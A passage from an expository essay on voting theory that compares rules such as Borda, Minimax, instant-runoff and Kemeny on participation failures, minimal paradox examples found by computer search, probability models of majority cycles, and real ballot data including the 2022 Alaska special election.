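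More familiar rules violate participation with fewer voters. The next table gives the largest electorate for which some rule of each kind satisfies participation with four candidates. The rules in the last two rows may return a tie, so those results also depend on an assumption about how voters compare sets of winners.

| Kind of rule | Largest electorate |
|---|---|
| Always elects a candidate at the top of a Kemeny ranking | 3 |
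| Always elects a Minimax winner | 6 |
| Always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one | 11 |
| The same with ties allowed, if voters care about the worst tied winner | 13 |
| The same with ties allowed, if voters care about the best tied winner | 16 |

### Three candidates and Condorcet's own remedy

With three candidates, Minimax with a fixed tie-break satisfies participation for any number of voters. A new voter could make the result worse for themselves only if a candidate they rank below the previous winner overtook that winner. If they rank the previous winner first, all of the winner's margins rise by one vote, and no other candidate's worst margin can rise by more. If they rank the previous winner second, only their last-ranked candidate could make the result worse, but all of that candidate's margins fall by one vote, while the winner's worst margin falls by at most one.

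With four candidates, a voter may rank the previous winner second and the new winner third. The ballot can then increase the previous winner's biggest defeat, which is against the voter's first choice, and reduce the new winner's biggest defeat, which is against the voter's last choice.

With three candidates, Minimax is the same as Condorcet's remedy, so his advice to drop the smallest majority avoided the paradox almost two centuries before Fishburn and Brams described it. Brandt, Dong and Peters also proved that if doubling every ballot doesn't change a Condorcet-consistent rule's result, the rule can satisfy participation with three candidates only if its winners are always Minimax winners, as Nanson's are. For rules that allow ties, their theorem assumes that voters judge a tie by the winner they like best.

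Black's rule, which uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner, can leave voters worse off for voting. In the first of the two districts above, with 5 ABC, 4 BCA and 2 CAB ballots, it elects B. Suppose two voters with the ballot BAC join, one after the other. After the first joins, A and C tie, so there is still no Condorcet winner and B wins on the Borda count. After the second joins, A beats both B and C by 7 to 6 and wins. The second voter ranked B first, and B would have won without that vote.

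For elections with more candidates, a weaker alternative to the participation criterion is positive involvement, which requires that adding a voter who ranks the winner first never makes that candidate lose. Minimax satisfies this with any number of candidates, but with four or more it can elect a Condorcet loser, the same fault Borda found in plurality.

Holliday proved that this is part of a wider conflict. No rule for elections with five candidates can satisfy all of these requirements:

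- It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one.
- It never elects a Condorcet loser.
- It satisfies positive involvement.
- Any tied candidate can become the sole winner if one suitable voter joins.

The Borda count satisfies every requirement except the first, and Minimax satisfies every requirement except the second. The last requirement keeps ties from being too common. Relaxing it to allow two additional voters, or any other fixed number, doesn't remove the conflict. *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* (Duddy, 2013) gives a related result for ballots on which voters may rank candidates as equal.

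### Are these failures worse than rejecting a majority winner?

Supporters of pairwise majorities can reply that both failures require an electorate with no Condorcet winner, because of a cycle or a tie. A candidate who is the Condorcet winner in two electorates is also the Condorcet winner when they are merged. A single new voter changes each pairwise margin by only one vote, which isn't enough to reverse a majority, so if there is a Condorcet winner both with and without that voter, it is the same candidate. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, the electorate without a Condorcet winner is the group of 33, which nobody would have a practical reason to count separately.

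The failures are therefore rarer than the theorems might suggest, though how rare depends on how often majorities cycle or tie. Brandt, Matthäus and Saile remark in *Minimal voting paradoxes* (2022) that many voting paradoxes require "rather contrived circumstances". But rarity alone cannot settle whether these rules are better than the Borda count, because a supporter of the Borda count can argue that elections in which it rejects a Condorcet winner are rare too.

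The better reply is that failing to elect the pairwise winner is more serious. If the Borda count elects B among the 81 voters, 41 of them prefer A to the winner, and this majority could reverse the result by acting together. A voter who would have done better by staying home usually cannot know this beforehand, and one ballot rarely changes the result of a large election. This is less reassuring for a small committee whose members know each other's views, and Kemeny's rule can fail with only four members.

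Giving up majority rule also has a disadvantage. Dasgupta and Maskin proved that when preferences are restricted so that cycles cannot occur, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies a list of standard requirements, including independence of irrelevant alternatives and resistance to strategic voting. In those elections, reinforcement and participation give no reason to prefer points. The case for points is strongest where cycles do occur, but even there points offer limited protection. Among Condorcet's 81 voters, nine ABC voters can make A win the Borda count by writing ACB. If the same nine stayed home, B would win by 172 points to 155. They have good reason to vote, as participation requires, but also to misreport their preferences.

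## Lists of voting failures and computer searches for the smallest examples

Rules that each seem reasonable can disagree completely about the same ballots. In *Minimal voting paradoxes*, Brandt and colleagues give an election with 14 voters in which five rules elect five different candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | ACBDE |
| 4 | EBCDA |
| 3 | DCBEA |
| 2 | BDECA |

| Candidate | First places | Pairwise comparisons won | Borda points |
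|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 36 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 27 |
| E | 4 | 1 | 23 |

Plurality elects A, although nine of the 14 voters put A last. Plurality with runoff elects E, who beats A by 9 to 5 in the second vote. Instant-runoff voting first removes C, who has no first places, and then B, whose two ballots go to D. A and D then have five votes each and E has four, so E is removed next. E's ballots also go to D, who beats A by 9 to 5.

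C beats A and D by 9 to 5, and B and E by 8 to 6, so every Condorcet-consistent rule elects C. The Borda count elects B, which beats D by 11 to 3 and E by 10 to 4, wider margins than C has over either.

The mathematician Michel Balinski published an example of this kind in 2002, with 100 voters and six different rankings. The 100-voter profile in Procaccia and Singh's lecture notes appears to be the same example. Brandt and colleagues showed that any such example needs at least four different rankings, and that one with exactly four needs at least 14 voters. Twelve voters with seven different rankings can produce the same disagreement.

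### From single examples to tables

Borda and Condorcet used their examples to attack one rule at a time. In *On the Relevance of Theoretical Results to Voting System Choice*, Hannu Nurmi (2012) dates the first systematic comparisons of many rules to the 1970s. Peter Fishburn published one in 1971, and Jeffrey Richelson wrote a series that ended in 1979 with a summary Nurmi thinks may be the most extensive of its kind.

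In *Paradoxes of Voting*, Fishburn (1974) looked for the most extreme form of each of five kinds of failure. One concerns assemblies that vote on two options at a time and drop the loser. Suppose three voters rank the options CDBA, ACDB and BACD. A beats C, B then beats A, and D then beats B, all by 2 to 1. D wins, although all three voters prefer C to D. Another generalizes Condorcet's objection to Borda, with a Condorcet winner that trails some rival under every scoring rule that gives more points for a higher place. Fishburn also generated random profiles by computer, and the results suggested that the most extreme forms would almost never arise in practice.

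Nurmi compared 13 rules on nine requirements in *E Pluribus Unum*, and Nurmi (1983), in *Voting Procedures*, traced this line of research back to Borda and Condorcet. Such a comparison produces a table with a row for each rule and a column for each requirement. One counterexample justifies a "no", but a "yes" needs a proof, so mistakes are easy to make. For example, a table of 12 rules and nine requirements in *Applied Social Choice* wrongly marks Black's rule as immune to the no-show paradox, even though Moulin's theorem covers that rule.

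In *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, Dan Felsenthal (2010) defines a voting paradox as an undesirable result that may at first surprise some people. He calls a paradox simple if it appears in a single election, as when the Condorcet loser wins. A conditional paradox appears only when one compares two elections that differ in one respect, for example because a voter stays home or a losing candidate withdraws.

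One of his conditional examples shows how a candidate can lose by gaining support. It has 17 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | ABC |
| 2 | ACB |
| 4 | BAC |
| 2 | BCA |
| 4 | CAB |
| 2 | CBA |

Under plurality with runoff, A is eliminated with five first-place votes, and B beats C by 9 to 8. If the two CBA voters move B up to first place, C is eliminated instead, and B loses to A by 9 to 8. Instant-runoff voting gives the same results because the two rules work the same way with three candidates.

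### Searching for the smallest election

Many examples in these catalogues took a lot of work to find and were larger than necessary. Brandt and colleagues searched for the smallest ones by turning each failure into an integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers. For each voter *i* and each pair of candidates X and Y, a variable *p*ᵢ(X, Y) is 1 if the voter ranks X above Y and 0 otherwise. Two conditions ensure that each voter has a proper ranking:

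*p*ᵢ(X, Y) + *p*ᵢ(Y, X) = 1

*p*ᵢ(X, Y) + *p*ᵢ(Y, Z) + *p*ᵢ(Z, X) ≤ 2

The equation requires the voter to prefer either X to Y or Y to X, and the inequality rules out circular preferences. The solutions are therefore exactly the profiles.

Further inequalities describe the failure. In Borda's example with 21 voters, the plurality winner is the Condorcet loser. Let A be this candidate and *n* the number of voters. A is the Condorcet loser if, for every other candidate X, the sum of *p*ᵢ(X, A) over all voters is greater than *n*/2. Expressing A's plurality win requires another variable, *t*ᵢ(X), which is 1 if voter *i* ranks X first and 0 otherwise. The condition *t*ᵢ(X) ≤ *p*ᵢ(X, Y) for every other candidate Y makes it 0 if the voter ranks anyone above X, and extra inequalities make it 1 if not. A wins if the sum of *t*ᵢ(A) over all voters is greater than the sum of *t*ᵢ(X) for every other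 X.

A solver then either finds a profile with the failure or proves that no profile of that size has it. Brandt and colleagues increased the number of voters or candidates until the solver found a failure. This worked for elections with up to 20 voters and 10 candidates, which have about 10¹³¹ possible profiles. Their program takes a known rule and searches for ballots on which it fails, whereas the SAT solver behind the twelve-voter proof of Moulin's theorem searched for a rule that satisfies certain requirements.

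| Rule | Failure | Smallest with fewest candidates | Smallest with fewest voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | elects a Condorcet loser | 3 candidates, 7 voters | 4 candidates, 5 voters |
| Borda count | does not elect the Condorcet winner | 3 candidates, 5 voters | 4 candidates, 3 voters |
| Instant-runoff voting | does not elect the Condorcet winner | 3 candidates, 5 voters | the same |
| Instant-runoff voting | winner loses after gaining support | 3 candidates, 17 voters | 4 candidates, 15 voters |
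| Black's rule | no-show paradox | 3 candidates, 9 voters | 5 candidates, 5 voters |
| Minimax | elects a Condorcet loser | 4 candidates, 9 voters | 6 candidates, 5 voters |

Counting first places confirms the numbers for plurality. A Condorcet loser must have fewer than half of them. If A wins with two first places, each rival has at most one, so with three candidates there are at most four voters and A has at least half of the first places. A fourth candidate allows a fifth voter, and A can then be the Condorcet loser. With three candidates, A needs three first places and the rivals two each, the same seven-voter split as in the discussion of Borda's example. Felsenthal's 17-voter example is also as small as possible for three candidates.

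Five voters are enough for the Borda count to defeat a Condorcet winner. With three ABC ballots and two BCA ballots, A is first on three of the five, but B wins by 7 points to 6. With four candidates, three voters are enough, since two ABCD ballots and one BCDA ballot also put B ahead of A by 7 points to 6. Instant-runoff voting can also defeat a Condorcet winner with five voters. With two ABC ballots, two CBA ballots and one BAC ballot, B would beat both A and C head to head by 3 to 2 but is eliminated first. Felsenthal's published catalogue had used 85 voters to show this failure of instant-runoff voting.

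The five-voter example for Minimax has one ballot each of FABCDE, FBCDEA, CDEABF, DEABCF and EABCDF. F loses to every other candidate by 3 to 2. But A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E and E beats A, each by 4 to 1. F's worst defeat is therefore the smallest, so F wins, although three of the five voters put F last.

Brandt and colleagues counted only elections without ties, which affects the size of some of the smallest examples. Minimax needs nine voters and four candidates to produce the no-show paradox without ties, but seven voters are enough if one considers every way of breaking ties. Copeland's rule gives a point for each pairwise victory and half a point for each tie. With three candidates, it has none of the nine failures in the study, partly because it declares a three-way tie whenever majorities form a cycle, and the search excludes those elections.

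Brandt and colleagues recommend Nanson's rule for elections with three candidates, where it is easy to explain because it needs only one Borda count and at most one runoff.

### Two mistaken claims

The search also refuted two claims that Felsenthal and Nurmi had published in 2019. They had written that under instant-runoff voting, and under a rule called Bucklin's method, nobody can gain by staying home if the candidate who would otherwise win is the Condorcet winner. The following 16 voters show why this is wrong for instant-runoff voting:

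| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | ABCD |
| 5 | BACD |
| 3 | CABD |
| 2 | DCAB |
| 2 | DBAC |

A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 9 to 7, C by 11 to 5 and D by 12 to 4. If everyone votes, C is eliminated first and C's ballots transfer to A. D is eliminated next, and A beats B by 9 to 7. If the two DBAC voters don't vote, D is eliminated first instead, and the remaining D ballots transfer to C. A then has four votes and B and C have five each, so A is eliminated, and B beats C by 9 to 5. By not voting, the two DBAC voters get B, whom they prefer to A.

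Felsenthal and Nurmi had overlooked that when these voters leave, the order of elimination can change so that A never faces B. The claim seems plausible because A's lead over B does grow without these voters.

Bucklin's method counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until a candidate has a majority. They had overlooked that, with this method, a rival may reach a majority a round earlier when there are fewer voters.

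### What the totals leave out

The published version of Felsenthal's table covers 18 rules and 15 paradoxes. Plurality and the Borda count tie for the fewest failures, with six each, while Kemeny's rule has seven and instant-runoff voting has ten. Felsenthal warns that these totals may be meaningless or even misleading.

These counts depend on how the failures are divided up and which ones are included. Plurality gets one mark because it can elect a Condorcet loser and another because it can elect a candidate whom most voters put last, but any candidate whom most voters put last is a Condorcet loser. In the 2010 draft, plurality's six failures included the possibility of majority cycles. The published table no longer counts this against plurality, but adds a mark for rules that can elect the same candidate after every voter reverses their ranking. Plurality does this with the ballots ABC,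 ACB, BCA and CBA. Reversing them gives the same four ballots, so A wins both times.

Felsenthal also identifies failures he considers especially serious. These include electing a Condorcet loser, not electing a candidate whom a majority ranks first, electing a candidate when every voter prefers a particular rival, and letting a winner lose by gaining support. He thinks there is wide agreement that any one of these should disqualify a rule, however rarely it happens. Of the rules that always elect a Condorcet winner, only Black's, Copeland's and Kemeny's avoid them all. Felsenthal rejects Black's for a related fault and chooses Kemeny's over Copeland's, mainly because it produces fewer ties when there are few candidates.

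These failures are probably not all as serious as he suggests. In one of his examples, three voters rank the candidates ABCD, CABD and DABC. They use approval voting, and each approves their top three. A and B tie with three votes each, so a random tie-break could elect B, although everyone prefers A to B. The table lists this as an especially serious failure, even though all three voters approved B.

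The tables also don't show how often failures occur. In *Nice, but Are They Relevant?*, Nurmi describes how studies of many rules and properties replaced the earlier focus on one flaw in one rule. The slides for the talk of the same title include a nine-voter election in which any of the five candidates can win, depending on the rule. Four voters rank the candidates ABCDE, three EDBCA and two DCBEA. Plurality elects A, the Borda count elects B, Condorcet-consistent rules elect D, and plurality with runoff elects E. Approval voting can elect C if the ABCDE voters approve three candidates, the DCBEA voters two and the EDBCA voters one. The slides describe this as only a theoretical example and add that even a little consensus among voters makes rules agree more.

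But with these rankings, approval voting can elect any of the five candidates. A wins if everyone approves only their first choice, D if everyone approves their top two, and B if everyone approves their top three. E wins if the two DCBEA voters approve their top four and everyone else approves only their first choice. Rules like this are hard to represent in a table that describes voters only by their rankings.

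The smallest examples don't measure frequency either. The Borda count can miss a Condorcet winner with five voters and three candidates, while plurality can do so only with at least seven voters, but this doesn't mean the Borda count misses more of them in larger elections. The sizes are most useful to small committees. For instance, four people using plurality can't elect a Condorcet loser unless there is a tie for first place.

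### A vote among voting theorists

Felsenthal wrote his catalogue for a workshop on voting procedures in Normandy in the summer of 2010. On the last day, the participants voted on which rule their town should use to elect its mayor. Laslier (2011), in *And the loser is... Plurality Voting*, reports that 22 people used approval voting to choose among 18 rules, and approved an average of 3.55 each.

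| Rule | Votes (of 22) | Failures in Felsenthal's table (of 15) | Especially serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Copeland | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Kemeny | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Plurality with runoff | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Minimax | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Borda count | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Black | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Nanson | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Plurality | 0 | 6 | 2 |

Approval voting won, although it has more of the especially serious failures than any other rule in Felsenthal's table. Instant-runoff voting came second, even though no rule has more failures in total. Felsenthal himself voted only for Kemeny's and Copeland's rules, and ranked approval voting below plurality. Most of his colleagues evidently didn't share his view of which failures should disqualify a rule.

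Their written comments help explain this. Several put simplicity first, since a town's voters have to understand how the count works. William Gehrlein, who studies how often voting failures occur, wrote that one can always invent an election that makes a rule look bad, and that the only practical response is to ask how likely such elections are. Nicholas Miller pointed out that plurality works well in most American general elections because they effectively have only two candidates.

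The vote is weak evidence about which rule is best. Some participants had a large electorate in mind and others a city council. They had made up the list of rules on the spot and had little time to think. The ballots also show little about preferences between particular rules. For example, half of the voters approved both approval voting and instant-runoff voting (seven people) or neither (four). William Zwicker, who had suggested using approval voting, approved many rules partly to make plurality look bad. Still, the result against plurality is hard to dismiss, because participants could approve as many rules as they liked and none approved plurality.

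Theorists have also used approval voting in real elections, including one to fill eight seats on the council of the Society for Social Choice and Welfare (2023).

### Electing by lottery

None of the 18 rules on the ballot in Normandy chooses the winner by lottery, which Laslier regretted. Brandt and colleagues end their study with a rule that does, maximal lotteries, which Fishburn proposed in 1984. It sets each candidate's probability of winning so that a candidate drawn with these probabilities receives, on average, at least as many votes as any fixed opponent they are compared with.

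In Condorcet's second election with 60 voters, A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C by 24, and C beats A by 10. The maximal lottery gives A a 60% chance of winning, B 25% and C 15%. B loses to A by 6 votes and C beats A by 10, so the lottery's average margin against A is 0.25 × (−6) + 0.15 × 10 = 0. Its average margins against B and C are also zero. Condorcet's own remedy elects B instead of A, the lottery's most likely winner.

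The rule always gives a Condorcet winner a probability of 1 of winning and a Condorcet loser a probability of 0. It also avoids the other failures in the study when they are restated for lotteries, but some of the restated requirements are weaker than the originals. A candidate with some chance of winning who gains support will still have a chance, but it may be smaller. A voter's ranking of the candidates never guarantees that staying home will help them, but it may help some voters, depending on how strongly they prefer one candidate to another. Both exceptions arise only when there is no Condorcet winner.

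Under the restated form of reinforcement, if two electorates produce the same lottery, merging them must produce it again. This holds for almost all profiles, but it doesn't restrict the many mergers in which the two lotteries differ. Condorcet's 81 voters divide into 33 who form balanced cycles and 48 others. The 33 give A, B and C a one-third chance each, while the 48 elect B with certainty. Because these lotteries differ, the requirement doesn't apply, and the merged electorate elects A with certainty, even though A had no chance among the 48.

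## How often the failures occur in models and in real ballots

Condorcet wrote in 1793 that after considering the results, "we still need to determine their probability" (quoted in Gehrlein and Lepelley, *Voting Paradoxes and Group Coherence*, 2011). Researchers now calculate such probabilities from models of how people vote, simulate elections by computer, and apply rival rules to real ballots.

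### Two random models

In the impartial culture model, each voter independently has an equal chance of holding any ranking. In the impartial anonymous culture model, only the number of voters with each ranking matters, and every possible set of these numbers is equally likely.

The two models give different results even with three voters and three candidates. The first model has 6³ = 216 equally likely lists of ballots. A majority cycle needs one ballot each of ABC, BCA and CAB, or of the three reverse rankings. The voters can cast each set in six ways, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%. The second model has 56 equally likely divisions, and two of them are cycles, so the probability is 3.6%. All three voters cast the same ballot with probability 10.7% in the second model, compared with 2.8% in the first.

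The models differ much more in large electorates. If a million voters choose their rankings by rolling dice, A and B usually finish within one or two thousand votes of each other head to head. In the second model, A's share against B has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so a 60% to 40% result is not unusual.

For very many dice-rolling voters, the probability of a cycle takes only a short calculation. A has an even chance of beating B and an even chance of beating C, but the two results are related, because a voter who ranks A above B also ranks A above C two-thirds of the time. This gives the two margins a correlation of 1/3. The probability that A wins both comparisons is then

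1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.304.

Any of the three candidates could be the Condorcet winner, so the probability that one exists is 91.2%, and the probability of a cycle is the remaining 8.8%. In the second model, the probability of a cycle is exactly 1/16, or 6.25%.

The table gives the limits for three candidates as the number of voters grows. The rows about Condorcet winners and losers count only elections that have one.

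| Event | Every ranking equally likely for each voter | Every division equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Majority cycle | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| Plurality elects the Condorcet loser | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Plurality misses the Condorcet winner | 24.3% | 11.9% |
| Borda count misses the Condorcet winner | 9.9% | 8.9% |
| Instant-runoff voting misses the Condorcet winner | 3.7% | 3.1% |

Plurality misses the Condorcet winner about two and a half times as often as the Borda count in the first model, but only a third more often in the second. Instant-runoff voting misses the Condorcet winner least often. By Borda's standard, the corresponding failure is electing the candidate with the lowest Borda total. McCune and Wilson (2026) calculate in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* that instant-runoff voting does this in 2.8% of very large three-candidate elections in the first model and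 1.8% in the second.

Results are generally worse with four candidates. In *Computations of Volumes and Ehrhart Series in Four Candidates Elections*, Bruns, Ichim and Söger (2017) use the second model with very many voters and find no Condorcet winner in 16.2% of elections. When there is one, plurality fails to elect that candidate 25.7% of the time, and plurality with runoff 8.8%. When there is a Condorcet loser, plurality elects that candidate about 2.3% of the time. In *Another perspective on Borda's paradox*, Diss and Tlidi (2016) call a complete reversal of the pairwise order, as with Borda's 21 voters, a strict Borda paradox. Bruns and colleagues put its probability with four candidates at only 0.16% when the majorities form a ranking.

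### Models closer to real voters

Neither model plausibly describes an electorate. The first assumes that voters have no common tendency, but in a large electorate even a slight one would outweigh chance. If each of a million independent voters prefers A to B with probability 50.5%, A's expected lead is 10,000 votes, ten times the standard deviation of the lead. Condorcet's jury theorem uses the same reasoning to show that large majorities are reliable, and here the reasoning implies that cycles disappear.

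*Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes* (Brandt, Geist and Strobel, 2016) treats the two random models as worst cases and compares them with three others. In the first, voters make independent errors about a true ranking. In the second, each ballot makes further ballots with the same ranking more likely. The third, a spatial model, places voters and candidates at random points on a plane, and each voter ranks the candidates by distance.

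Minimax and Dodgson's rule are Condorcet-consistent, but both can elect a Condorcet loser. If every division of the electorate is equally likely, about 8% of very large four-candidate elections have a Condorcet loser and no Condorcet winner, so the failure could in principle be common. But Minimax elects the loser in only 0.06% of them. Its highest rate was 2.2%, with three voters, and the rate for Dodgson's rule never exceeded about 0.01%. The simulations agreed almost perfectly with exact calculations where these were possible.

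The real data supported the same conclusion. Brandt and colleagues examined 314 profiles of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Plurality elected the Condorcet loser in 12 of them, while Minimax and Dodgson's rule never did. They also used about 11 million four-candidate elections that other researchers had constructed from Netflix users' film ratings. Only 54,650 of these, or 0.5%, lacked a Condorcet winner, compared with 16.2% in the random model. The five-ballot example against Minimax is valid, but given these results, I don't think it is a good practical reason to reject the rule.

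Condorcet's complaint about Jack, that a losing candidate can decide the election between two others, is much harder to dismiss as rare. With 1,000 voters, four candidates and every division equally likely, removing one or more losing candidates can change the winner in about a third of elections under the Borda count, 16% under Minimax and 9% under Copeland's rule. In the spatial model, the share for the Borda count is still 20% or more. In the 314 real profiles, it happened 17 times for the Borda count, three times for Copeland's rule and once for Minimax. Every rule fails less often with real voters, but the Borda count still fails most often of the rules tested.

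*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) scores rules on Scottish ballots by how little their rankings change when candidates are removed and how closely they follow pairwise majorities. The Borda count most often scores highest on both measures. The paper compares it only with plurality, the single transferable vote and two rules that give one point to each of a voter's top two or top three choices. None of these is Condorcet-consistent, so the result doesn't conflict with the previous study.

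Another way to make a model realistic is to fit it to real elections. Plassmann and Tideman (2014) did this for three-candidate elections in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, then simulated elections under 14 rules and counted ties and nine kinds of paradox. Black's and Nanson's rules had most of these problems less often than the other rules, especially with few voters. Plurality, Bucklin's method and the rule that elects the candidate with the fewest last places tended to do worst, especially with many voters. Someone who cares mainly about one paradox can't rely on a comparison across all of them.

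Failure rates in a spatial model can vary widely depending on where the voters are. McCune and Wilson placed 4,001 voters and three candidates on a line. When the positions followed a bell curve, instant-runoff voting elected the candidate with the lowest Borda total in 1.7% of simulations. When the positions formed two equal, fairly separate camps, the rate was 8.9%. When each voter in those camps also had a 35% chance of naming only one candidate, the rate fell to 2.3%.

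### Cycles in real elections

Gehrlein and Lepelley list several dozen studies that looked for majority cycles in real votes. Many found one, but they warn that people are more likely to write about an election if they suspect a paradox in it. In 1992 Nicolaus Tideman examined a better sample of 87 elections, nearly all overseen by the Electoral Reform Society. The majorities formed a consistent order, allowing for ties, in 61 of them. Some of these elections had as many as 29 candidates, and a cycle among lower-placed candidates doesn't prevent a Condorcet winner. Elections with few candidates almost never had cycles.

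Newer collections are larger. Todd and Volić (2026) report these counts in *BallotRank*:

| Ballots | Elections | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australia | 328 | 100% |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Among the public and professional elections in the first three rows, only 16 of 1,936 had no Condorcet winner, far fewer than expected under either random model. The online polls that had a Condorcet winner averaged only 33 voters and nine options. Small electorates with many options produce more cycles and ties, so committees choosing among many options may see both more often.

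Both American exceptions were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Worlobah won under instant-runoff voting. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Condorcet's remedy drops the narrowest win, Manigo's, and elects Hutchinson, who also won the instant runoff.

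### The Alaska special election of August 2022

Alaska first used instant-runoff voting to fill a vacant seat in the US House of Representatives. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) includes a table of the ballots, leaving out write-in candidates. If a voter ranked only two candidates, the table lists the remaining candidate third.

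| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 27,165 | Begich, Palin, Peltola |
| 15,488 | Begich, Peltola, Palin |
| 11,181 | Begich only |
| 34,155 | Palin, Begich, Peltola |
| 3,678 | Palin, Peltola, Begich |
| 21,177 | Palin only |
| 47,407 | Peltola, Begich, Palin |
| 4,699 | Peltola, Palin, Begich |
| 23,650 | Peltola only |

Peltola has 75,756 first places, Palin 59,010 and Begich 53,834, so plurality elects Peltola. The pairwise totals leave out voters who ranked neither candidate of the pair:

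| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | 87,989 to 79,434 |
| Begich against Palin | 101,241 to 63,709 |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,244 to 86,175 |

Begich was the Condorcet winner and Palin the Condorcet loser. Instant-runoff voting eliminated Begich first, and Peltola then beat Palin. If Palin had not run, Begich would have won with the same rankings.

The Borda totals depend on how one scores ballots that name only one candidate. If the other two candidates split the remaining points, getting 1.5 each, Begich has 400,243.5 points, Peltola 375,457 and Palin 355,899.5. (Fox and Bruyns give slightly higher totals, apparently because they counted 63 more ballots ranking Peltola first, Begich second and Palin third.) Borda's and Condorcet's methods would therefore both have elected Begich, while plurality and instant-runoff voting elect Peltola.

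The voters who named only Palin leave some doubt about Begich's majority over Peltola. If at least 70% of them preferred Peltola to Begich, he would not have been the Condorcet winner, but that seems unlikely for supporters of a Republican. Other counts, with slightly different rules for irregular ballots, give the same result. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) puts Begich ahead of Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451, and *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) identifies him as the Condorcet winner from the ballot records.

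The same ballots contain two failures that are usually taught with invented elections. If 6,000 of the voters who named only Palin had put Peltola first, Palin would have dropped to 53,010 first places and been eliminated before Begich, who would then have beaten Peltola by 87,989 to 85,434. The 6,000 extra supporters would have made Peltola lose. If instead 5,177 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had stayed home, Palin would again have been eliminated first and Begich would have won, so by voting they helped elect Peltola, the candidate they liked least.

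A supporter of instant-runoff voting can reply that Begich was the first choice of only 29% of voters. McCune and Wilson note that when there are three candidates and one is a Condorcet winner, instant-runoff voting fails to elect that candidate only if they have the fewest first-place votes, and they doubt that voters would often accept a winner with so few. Elections like this one are also rare, which is why *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) calls the Alaskan ballots exceptional. Fox and Bruyns cite an earlier study in which instant-runoff voting missed the Condorcet winner in 1.1% of American elections. The best-known earlier case is the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, where the instant runoff elected Bob Kiss. Plurality would have elected Kurt Wright, but Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner and would have won the Borda count.

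### Borda's count on 421 American elections

Fox and Bruyns applied five versions of the Borda count to 421 American elections held between 2004 and 2023, all with ballots meant for instant-runoff voting. The first three versions differ only in how they treat incomplete ballots. Suppose a voter ranks three of five candidates:

- **Averaged:** the ranked candidates get 5, 4 and 3 points, and the other two share the remaining 3 points equally.
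- **Zero for unranked:** the ranked candidates get 5, 4 and 3 points, and the others nothing.
- **Reduced:** the ranked candidates get only 3, 2 and 1 points, and the others nothing.

The other two versions use the averaged treatment but not Borda's equal steps. In the quadratic version, each step is one point larger than the step below it, as in 11, 7, 4, 2, 1. The exponential version doubles the points with each higher rank, as in 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

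| Version | Misses the Condorcet winner (419 elections) | Rejects a majority's first choice (228) | Winner changes if losers withdraw (396) | Some voters could gain by shortening their ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 3.1% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 22.3% |
| Zero for unranked | 4.8% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 46.6% |
| Reduced | 5.5% | 1.3% | 9.6% | never |
| Quadratic | 3.3% | 0% | 5.1% | 17.8% |
| Exponential | 2.6% | 0% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

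The averaged version misses 13 Condorcet winners, a rate about a third of that in the random models for three candidates. But in 228 of the elections one candidate had a majority of first places, and these were mostly easy for any rule. In the other 191 elections with a Condorcet winner, the averaged version misses 12, or 6.3%, which is still below the models' rate but closer to it.

The averaged count rejected a majority's first choice once, in a 2022 election for the Alaska House. Sarah Vance, a Republican, had 4,960 of the 9,519 first places, but Louis Flora, an independent, would have won the averaged count by 92.5 points. Ginger Bryant was the third candidate, and most voters who ranked Bryant second put Flora first and Vance last. The election is a real counterpart to the textbook profile of 51 ABC and 49 BCA ballots, but one such case in 228 is weak evidence that the danger is serious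 in public elections.

Scoring rules with unequal steps between ranks can elect a Condorcet loser, but neither the quadratic nor the exponential version did so in these 421 elections. The exponential version failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two fewer elections than the averaged version, which is too small a difference to justify preferring it in general.

The treatment of incomplete ballots can matter more than the steps. In a two-candidate council election in San Leandro, California, in 2018, voters preferred Aguilar to Thomas by 11,902 to 11,358. If unranked candidates get no points, Thomas wins by 30,286 points to 30,226, because more of Thomas's supporters left second place blank. This version elected Condorcet losers only in two-candidate elections, where a simple majority vote would have avoided the problem.

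### Ballots cast under another rule

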